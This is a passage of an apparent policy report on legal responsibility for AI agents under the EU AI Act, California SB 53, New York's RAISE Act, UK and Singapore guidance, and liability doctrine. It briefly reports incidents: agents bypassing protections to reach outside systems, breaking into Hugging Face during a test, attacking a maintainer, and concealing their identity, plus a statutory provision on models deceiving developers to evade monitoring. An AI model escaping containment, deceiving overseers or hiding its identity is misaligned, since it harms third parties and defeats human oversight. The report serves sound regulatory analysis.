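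The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. This rule works for products that keep one design for years, but an agent's maker may replace the model, rewrite the harness and add tools several times a year. It is unclear which of these changes would end the exemption.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, and Article 25 determines when someone else takes over that role. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of any other system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

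The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the version of Article 25(2) that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. It has to supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The one exception is when the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

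The exception is fair to a provider whose customer has knowingly ignored its warnings, but combined with the draft guidelines, it means the duty to cooperate has little effect for general-purpose agents. If a provider has not consistently excluded high-risk uses, its agent is already high-risk, and the provider keeps all its duties when a customer uses the agent for recruitment. If the provider has consistently excluded those uses, it has very probably also "clearly specified" the limit, so it owes the customer no cooperation. The duty would mainly help people who rebrand or modify a high-risk system, or who repurpose a narrow product, such as using an invoice sorter for recruitment when its instructions don't mention that use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve this.

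Those guidelines will also need to explain what counts as changing a system's purpose. A company that builds a recruitment service on a general-purpose agent and sells it has clearly changed the agent's purpose. An employee who types a single instruction may have changed it too, or may only have misused the agent. If this is misuse, the firm remains a deployer and the agent remains outside the high-risk rules.

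An agent's behaviour can also drift as it adapts to what happens in use, without anyone deciding to change it. The Act allows for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance, but an unplanned change may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that fixes the model version and records what enters the agent's memory would have a stronger case for compliance, but would still have to decide which changes in behaviour are large enough to matter.

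Tool suppliers, such as the company behind a mail service or a database, are mostly neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the hardest many-hands problem that agents raise. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone whose tools, services or components it uses, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A supplier's duties therefore depend largely on negotiation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may offer voluntary template terms. Suppliers that make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

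The think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. With agents, for example, a provider can only make written agreements with suppliers it knows about, but users connect their own accounts, and some agents can find new services in the middle of a task. The provider may never have dealt with the company whose tool contributed to a harm.

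### The hiring backlog under Articles 6 and 25

Suppose the duties for listed uses had already applied when the office manager typed "clear the hiring backlog". Ranking job applicants is clearly a listed use, and would remain one even if the manager had checked the ranking before any refusals went out. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice. The duties of the platform company and the firm would have depended on how the platform company had described its agent.

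| The platform company's description | High-risk as sold? | Provider | Help owed to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with a line in the terms of service forbidding recruitment | Yes, under the draft guidelines | The platform company | Instructions for use and the other information due to a deployer |
| Suitable for office tasks, with recruitment and all other listed uses excluded throughout its materials | No | The firm, if it has changed the agent's purpose | None under Article 25(2) |
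| Made for sorting invoices, with no mention of recruitment | No | The firm, if it has changed the agent's purpose | Documentation, known limitations and technical access |

The candidates are best protected if the platform company relied on a line in its terms of service, because it would then have had to test and document the agent for recruitment, and the firm would have had a deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company can be a deployer without technical control over the system, and employees who act on its instructions are not deployers. The firm, not the office manager, would therefore answer to the authorities.

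The firm is worst off if the platform company has excluded recruitment everywhere, because the firm might then have a provider's duties for software that it did not build and cannot inspect. The Act lets small businesses document a system on a simplified form, but the firm would still lack the information to complete it. If the firm knew the rules, it would stop using the agent for recruitment, which is presumably what the law is meant to achieve. Otherwise, it could break the law without realising it, and nobody with a duty to explain the ranking would be able to do so.

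The parties would also answer to different authorities. The AI Office supervises the model provider, while national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, would supervise the platform company and the firm. If one corporate group had supplied both the model and the platform, the AI Office would generally supervise the platform too. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a member of the public can complain to a national authority but that the Act creates no right to sue. A candidate who wanted to sue would have to rely on another law.

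### Duties for the underlying model

The Act regulates the model inside an agent separately, and its duties for model providers already apply. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

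A model enters this group if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine any model provider that breaches its duties, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

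The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes in detail how providers can meet these duties. The European Parliament and Council state in the amending regulation that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following this one does. Only harmonised standards grant that presumption, and the European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Providers can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it gives them less legal protection than a harmonised standard would.

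The Code addresses agents more directly than the high-risk rules do. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its process, which begins with identifying risks. Every provider of a systemic-risk model must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other systemic risks that could follow from the model's capabilities and likely uses. They must consider sources of risk such as models that keep learning after release and models that collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them.

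Providers must also run tests that bring out what the model can do in practice, including when it is part of a larger system with tools. The tests must be open-ended so that they can reveal abilities nobody was looking for. This matters for agents because a model that gives a harmless answer to a question about hacking may behave differently when it can run a command, read the result and try again.

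The provider combines the tests with estimates of harm, reports of incidents and monitoring after release, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its own assessment. If the risk is too high, the provider has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It sends the AI Office a general framework that sets out its methods. It also sends a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. A regulator can check these documents, but they do not automatically reach the platform company or the firm that uses the agent.

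According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), the Code also requires a provider to allocate responsibility within its company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This guards against what happened to Elish's pilots, who had formal responsibility without the means to exercise it. But the rule covers only the model provider's own organisation, so it does not determine who owns a risk that arises between a model, a platform and a mail tool.

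A provider can test its model with tools, but it has to choose those tools without knowing every setting in which the model will be used. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore argue that managing an agent's risks has to continue after deployment. In the hiring case, the model provider could have tested whether its model ranked invented applicants fairly, but not with this firm's applications, one-line instruction and permission to send refusals, all of which came later. The Code mentions safeguards designed for agents but leaves providers to judge which are necessary.

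One skewed shortlist would also be too small to count as a systemic risk. The same skew in a model that thousands of employers used might count, because the definition includes serious effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. But someone would first have to compare results across employers.

Regulating the model still has advantages that later checks lack. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that might reproduce sensitive training data. Preventing this once, in the model, is more reliable than expecting every company that builds an agent to add its own filter.

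### Telling people that an agent is involved

Article 50(1), which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them are told they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission adopted its final guidelines on this article in July, but they are not binding.

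The guidelines define an interaction as a two-way exchange in which the system can respond to a person. It can be as short as one message and one reply, and the AI can start it. Agents are covered if they can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while they work, for example when making bookings, managing correspondence or negotiating contracts.

Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission also requires an agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting, to show who delegated authority to it and who is accountable for its actions. This makes the disclosure much more useful, because a candidate who knows only that an AI wrote a letter does not know whom to complain to. However, a provider could argue in court that the Commission has gone beyond the text of the Article.

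Under the guidelines, a provider that cannot tell in advance when its agent will interact with a person must build disclosure into the agent's architecture. It must also instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including one who represents a company. This rule largely avoids the difficulty with intended purpose, because the provider does not have to list every encounter in advance.

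An agent may not do so reliably. It has to work out that a person may read its message, and it has to follow an instruction that a user might override or that might be lost when the harness summarises a long history. A harness that adds a label to every outgoing email would be more dependable, but agents also reach people through web forms and other companies' services, where the harness may have no place to put a label.

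The duty also covers agents that work in groups, including an agent that never contacts a person itself but works with another that does. It does not cover exchanges between agents if nobody intends the outputs to reach a person. Agents must also identify themselves to the person instructing them at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation or report back. This includes steps where they rely on the work of other AI systems. The guidelines do not explain how providers should divide these duties when their agents work on the same job.

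Providers can choose how to make the disclosure, such as with an AI label at the top of an email or a spoken statement at the start of a call. The Commission also suggests digital credentials that others can verify. A notice in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough on its own. One prominent notice is usually enough, but providers will probably need to add reminders where people need to keep control of an agent's actions. Providers may omit the disclosure if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, which the Commission limits to cases where there is almost no doubt. This exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for a person's.

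Free and open-source systems also have to comply. An agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026, before the duty applied. Today, the provider of such an agent would have to design it to identify itself and the person behind it. This would be hard to enforce because someone who runs open-source software on their own computer can remove the disclosure. The Act also places no deployer duties on people who use an agent for purely personal purposes.

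The larger gap is for people whom an agent affects without interacting with them. In the hiring case, the agent emailed the candidates itself. If they could reply and it could answer, its emails should have carried a label and named the firm. It is less clear whether this applies if the refusals came from a no-reply address, because the guidelines require a genuinely responsive exchange.

If the manager had properly reviewed the refusals and sent them personally, Article 50(1) would not have required disclosure. The Commission says that actual review by the person who sends the message removes the duty, but the possibility of human review does not. Rejected candidates would then have received an email from a person about a decision that an agent had largely made, and candidates who never got a reply would have learned even less.

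Other articles partly fill this gap. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when such a decision seriously affects them. Both articles apply only if the agent is high-risk, so they offer candidates little before December 2027, or after that if the provider has successfully excluded recruitment. Until then, a candidate whom an agent ranked and a human rejected may have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR, to find out that an agent was involved.

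### A law built around fixed products

Gardhouse and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to the Act's focus on particular models and systems, which they call artefacts. The Act assumes that someone can identify an artefact's risks, attribute them to particular companies and reduce them. But an agent's risks can rise sharply when a user connects a bank account, even though the product and its classification stay the same. Regulators also get much of their information before a product's release, and even if it was accurate then, it may not cover what the agent does later.

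The European Commission says the Act's definitions already cover agents, although it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues agree, and they consider the lack of a separate category for agents deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition that would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy, adapting after deployment and influencing physical or virtual environments, all of which describe agents well.

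These positions are compatible. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents and say the problem is mainly that it fits them poorly. Their criticism is most convincing for classification and Article 25, where documents written before a sale largely determine who has which duties. A provider can therefore avoid most of the duties by drafting those documents carefully, while a customer can take them on by typing a one-sentence instruction.

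The criticism is weaker for the Code of Practice and Article 50. The Code requires providers to test models with tools and to keep monitoring them after release, and the guidelines on Article 50 explain how an agent must behave in unforeseen encounters. Under the draft guidelines on classification, a system's classification also depends less on the provider's stated purpose and more on what the system can foreseeably do. The Commission can therefore partly adapt a product law to agents without new legislation, but this depends on guidance that courts are free to reject.

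Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that lawmakers pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour, and draw on areas such as contract, tort and financial law. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already have to report. They mention state laws in California and New York that base the main duties on the developer's characteristics. This avoids classifying each product, but it can miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

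A rule about permissions could have helped in the hiring case. If the law had required human approval before an agent sent decisions to large numbers of people, the requirement would have applied regardless of what the platform company wrote in its brochure. Lawmakers would still have to decide which actions need approval, and an agent with enough tools can take actions they did not think to list.

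## Other laws, regulators' statements and court cases

A law can assign duties without listing an agent's uses or actions. California and New York place duties on the companies that train the most advanced models, whatever customers later do with those models. Regulators in the UK and Singapore focus on whoever deploys an agent, and courts decide who should pay after someone has been harmed. None of these approaches requires predicting what an office manager will ask an agent to do, but each leaves out someone in the hiring case.

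### Duties based on the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the figure in the EU AI Act. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

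Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report gives the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. A developer that lists the intended use as "general-purpose" has the same duties as one that lists "programming", so it has no reason to word the description strategically.

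*California SB 53* (2025) also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The last two describe agents fairly well.

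Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Legislators narrowed the list in this way while considering the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might therefore go unreported, unless it had also deceived its developer in that way.

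New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles the Californian law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same computing threshold as California's and says that large frontier developers must establish and publish safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment defined these developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

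New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the law sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the attorney general sue developers that fail to report or that make false statements. The law gives private individuals no right to sue.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law, she stated that a developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows if an unaffiliated company has modified the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her statement. This allowance is sensible, but it could leave the public record thinnest for incidents involving several companies. Neither law requires the company that modified the model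 to supply the missing information unless it is a frontier developer itself.

In the hiring case, only the model provider could have duties under these laws. The platform company built its agent on someone else's model, so it isn't a frontier developer, however capable the agent is. The laws also don't cover a company that trains its own model with less computing power than the threshold. If a company passes the threshold but earns less than $500 million, California requires a basic transparency report and incident reports from it, but no safety framework.

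Legislators had reasons to base the thresholds on revenue and computing use. The laws address catastrophes, which the most advanced models are most likely to cause, and a developer knows both figures on the day it releases a model. But regulators can't tell from either figure which tools an agent can use. A ten-person company can connect a rented model to thousands of customers' bank accounts without having to report to regulators in California or New York.

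### Duties based on deployment

The UK has no general AI statute, so its regulators apply older laws to whoever uses an agent. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the competition authority (CMA), the financial regulator (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) stated that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The paper describes itself as a look ahead, not as regulatory policy.

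The four regulators then issued a formal joint statement on 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. The ICO had already taken the same position in its own January report on agents, writing that AI agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility for data processing" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

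This approach avoids the EU's classification problem, because a firm's duties under data protection or consumer law don't depend on how a supplier described the software. The drawback is that one agent can fall under many laws at once. The DRCF gives the example of a shop's AI assistant, which could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and consumer law. The DRCF also accepts that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents work together and errors pass from one to the next. It suggests mapping such systems and setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval.

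UK financial rules make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. Reed and colleagues point out that this assumes a human who can foresee the risks and devise controls. They cite the Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in 2026, as recognising that the regulator might be unable to identify who is in practice responsible for an AI-mediated decision, or that the responsible person might lack meaningful control. In November 2026 the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as for financial firms. Suppliers are often outside the FCA's usual remit, so addressing them directly is a step towards sharing the burden between them and financial firms.

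#### The ICO's questions

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation: "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". An enquiry is a request for information, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The ICO has formal investigations open into X and xAI, but those concern personal data and sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot.

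The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how organisations handle personal data when they use agents. The 37-page document covers six themes and, for each, sets out the difficulty, what the ICO expects and what it wants to know (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document is not binding, but the responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

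*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence across the six themes. Transparency has the most, with eight, including how firms use summaries and audit trails to show what an agent did and with whose data. The ICO has presumably not settled what a good record looks like, since it is asking how firms keep usable ones. Under accountability, it asks what developers should tell deployers so that they can work out who is the controller and who is a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. It also asks whether uncertainty about the law has delayed or stopped deployments.

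If the hiring firm were British, it would almost certainly be the controller for the job applications. The platform company would probably be its processor, unless it used the applications for a purpose of its own, such as improving its product. UK law would also let the candidates contest a significant decision that software had made without meaningful human involvement, and ask for a person to review it. This right doesn't depend on the EU's high-risk rules taking effect, but candidates could use it only if they knew or suspected that software had made the decision.

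The ICO wrote that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" of AI agents, and that organisations also need governance and technical solutions. This is a mild concession, because it leaves open the possibility that good engineering could solve the problems.

The other admission is more serious but concerns how companies train models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports the regulator's view that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law at all. The ICO has raised this with the government. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, one unsolved problem is how people can have their details removed from a model already trained on them. An agent built on such a model has the same problem, and the firm that deploys the agent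 can do nothing about it.

Ten large developers have made or promised changes, such as clearer information about training data, and the ICO is checking whether they deliver. Relations between regulators and developers seem less settled over agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents and, according to the DRCF (2026), set out what they expect of firms bringing such products to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore also points out that this work is mostly about consumers, although people will use the same agents to deal with public services, where a mistake may be much harder to put right than a bad purchase. No senior figure in government appears to have published a position on this use.

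#### Singapore's voluntary guide

Singapore's framework for agents, first published in January 2026, gives more practical detail than the British statements. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users act responsibly. They should also choose suitable tasks, restrict the agent's tools and data, and decide which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones.

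Under the guide, organisations should divide responsibilities among their own staff and in contracts with suppliers. They should also check for the risk that approvers are tired or trust the agent too much, which partly addresses the worry that approval prompts only produce someone to blame. The guide is voluntary, but organisations stay legally responsible for what their agents do. A firm that had read it would probably not have let an agent reject several hundred people unsupervised, but the guide gives candidates no remedy if a firm hasn't read it.

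### Claims after harm

Someone who wants compensation usually has to bring the claim under a legal doctrine much older than AI. The broad requirements are as follows, though details vary by country.

| Basis of claim | What the claimant must prove | Where an agent's unpredictability hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, which caused harm of a foreseeable kind | The defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it |
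| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of damage that the law covers | The behaviour may not recur, so a defect is hard to demonstrate |
| Agency | The wrongdoer acted for the defendant, within the authority or job that the defendant had given them | Software is not a legal person, and a surprising act may look unauthorised |

#### Negligence

Foreseeability causes the most trouble. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that people could not foresee many, perhaps most, AI errors unless the system is explainable. Whether this defeats a claim depends on how generally a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns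 from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a company might be liable for an agent that deletes a customer's files, even if the steps that led to the deletion were unforeseeable.

The claimant still has to show that a reasonable company would have taken a particular precaution and that it would have made a difference. This may require records of the agent's tool calls and permissions, and the model's earlier test results, most of which other people hold. Negligence also rarely covers purely financial loss. A rejected candidate who has lost only the chance of a job would do better under discrimination law, which in many countries can hold an employer liable for a biased selection process without proof of carelessness. But showing bias usually requires data on how the agent ranked all the candidates, and a single candidate has only their own rejection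 as evidence.

A claim can succeed with little technical evidence when the facts are simple. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to give him the discount. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

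The decision carries limited weight as a precedent for agents, though it is often cited as one. It binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave wrong information, which Moffatt could prove with a screenshot. Nobody had to explain why the software gave that answer. The decision does suggest that blaming the AI will fail as a defence when a company has made that AI available to its customers.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, will test foreseeability on a much larger scale. The state sued after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the break-in was a foreseeable result, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month. The case is less than three weeks old, and these are still only allegations.

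The theory requires only that a company running capable agents in a security test could have expected some of them to get out if the barriers were weak, not that anyone foresaw the route the agents took. That seems a reasonable description of the risk. A defendant could reply that it had taken the precautions standard at the time, and the court would then have to decide what reasonable care means in an industry with few settled standards. Published safety frameworks could matter because a company that has described a risk in its own documents will find it hard to call that risk unforeseeable.

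#### Product liability

Product liability mostly doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so for some time the law that applies to an agent may depend on when its maker released it.

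Under the new rules, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, how other products used with it could foreseeably affect it, and its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. The Directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This matters for agents because it treats unpredictability as part of what the manufacturer chose to sell.

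The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries, it can also escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Makers of agents will probably argue about this defence more than any other.

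The Directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Someone may therefore have a claim if an agent deletes their family photographs. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so there is generally no claim when an agent overpays for a plane ticket or unfairly rejects a job applicant.

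The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from 2022, would have covered some of these cases. It would have made it easier to sue over fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

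The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when companies' experiments harm outsiders. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. The two sides are partly discussing different problems, because the Act lets regulators fine a company, but the fine doesn't compensate a business whose servers an agent has damaged.

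#### Agency

Under agency law, a principal is bound by what its agent does with actual authority, and sometimes by what the agent appeared to have authority to do. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A claimant might argue that a company should be responsible for its software's acts in the same way. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, so courts tend to treat its acts as the company's own or treat it as a tool.

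Contracts are the easiest case. Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. Under it, whoever uses the system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shop could therefore hold a customer to an agent's order for 10 printer cartridges, but perhaps not for 10,000. The rule handles unpredictability neatly because responsibility depends on what the other party could see. However, the model law has no force until a country adopts it, and it doesn't deal with people who never made a contract.

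Agency law can also apply to the software's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional job of screening out candidates. The judge has not found that Workday discriminated. If the theory holds, applicants rejected by such software could hold its supplier directly liable, even though the employer chose to use it.

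### A dispute over an undisclosed agent

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns whether an agent may use a website without identifying itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. It alleges that Comet disguised its agent's activity as a person's browsing, that Perplexity refused requests to stop, and that this conduct broke federal and state laws against unauthorised computer access.

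Perplexity answered that its agent acts for the user with the user's permission, so it doesn't need to identify itself any more than the user does. It accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Amazon runs its own shopping assistants.

In March 2026 the judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding it likely that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither decision settled the case, because the injunction reflects the judge's view of who will probably win, and the hold only suspends it while the appeal judges consider the matter.

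Whether an agent needs the site's permission as well as the user's could affect every agent that works on other companies' websites. If the user's permission is enough, a site may struggle to find out which visitors are agents. If the site's permission is also necessary, large websites can in effect require agents to identify themselves, and can then shut out those that compete with their own. The EU's disclosure rule would not settle this, because it protects people who interact with an AI and barely addresses companies' servers. A private right to exclude agents is also an odd basis for transparency, because the site owner can waive it whenever disclosure doesn't suit its business.

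### Who should bear the liability?

Most of these laws hold the deployer responsible, and many people object that deployers are the least able to inspect the model. Heaton tells ordinary businesses that they are responsible under UK data protection law and that the company that built the tool mostly is not. But Reed and colleagues warn that the developer may know of faults the deployer cannot discover. The burden is worse for small firms. In the DRCF's discussions with industry about agents, participants said that smaller organisations, start-ups and sole traders in particular needed clearer guidance on privacy rules.

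The model's opacity is a weaker objection than it looks when the harm depends on the agent's permissions. The office manager didn't need to understand a neural network to see that an agent with access to the outbox could send hundreds of refusals. The firm chose the task, connected the accounts and could have left the final step to a person. Nobody else in the chain could have made those choices. Excusing the firm because the model is opaque would remove the incentive to make them carefully.

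It is much stronger for hidden faults. Suppose the model consistently ranked applicants with career breaks lower, and the model provider had seen this in testing. A careful manager could read 20 applications and find each ranking defensible. The pattern would show up only across hundreds of decisions, perhaps at many employers. A small firm doesn't have that much data, and it lacks the bargaining power to demand test results from its supplier. If the firm had to pay in full, the candidate would be compensated, but the company that could have fixed the fault would pay nothing.

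Moving all liability to the model developer would create the opposite problem. The developer could correct the skewed ranking, but it can't know that a customer has connected the outbox. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, goes partway towards this. According to the news site Transformer in December 2026, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If "unintended" covered any result the developer hadn't wanted, developers would in effect insure every careless deployment, and would probably respond by restricting what customers can do. Rossini (2026), by contrast, sees remaining gaps in liability especially among model developers in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*.

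A fairer arrangement would let the injured person claim from the deployer, whom they can usually identify, and let the deployer recover from a supplier whose hidden fault caused the harm. Ordinary contract law already permits such recovery, but suppliers' standard terms often exclude or cap it, and a small customer can't negotiate those terms away. The EU's new product rules go further by giving the injured person a direct claim against the manufacturer, which no contract can exclude. These rules cover only certain kinds of damage, so the firm and the rejected candidate would both still have to prove what happened inside software that neither can examine.

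## Audits of what agent developers publish

A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but a customer choosing an agent, or a candidate rejected by one, usually has to rely on what the developer publishes. Academic researchers run two regular audits of this material. The AI Agent Index examines agents as products, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index examines the companies that develop the models inside them. In both, researchers have found that developers publish more about what their products can do than about the risks.

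### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 products for the 2025 edition and kept 30. Each had to meet their working definition of an agent, be publicly available, work without programming and handle general-purpose tasks. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a web browser, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

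For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, ranging from the developer's legal name to its safety test results. They relied on documents, websites, demonstrations and other public information as of 31 December 2025, and did not test how the agents behaved. A second researcher checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but fewer than a quarter replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

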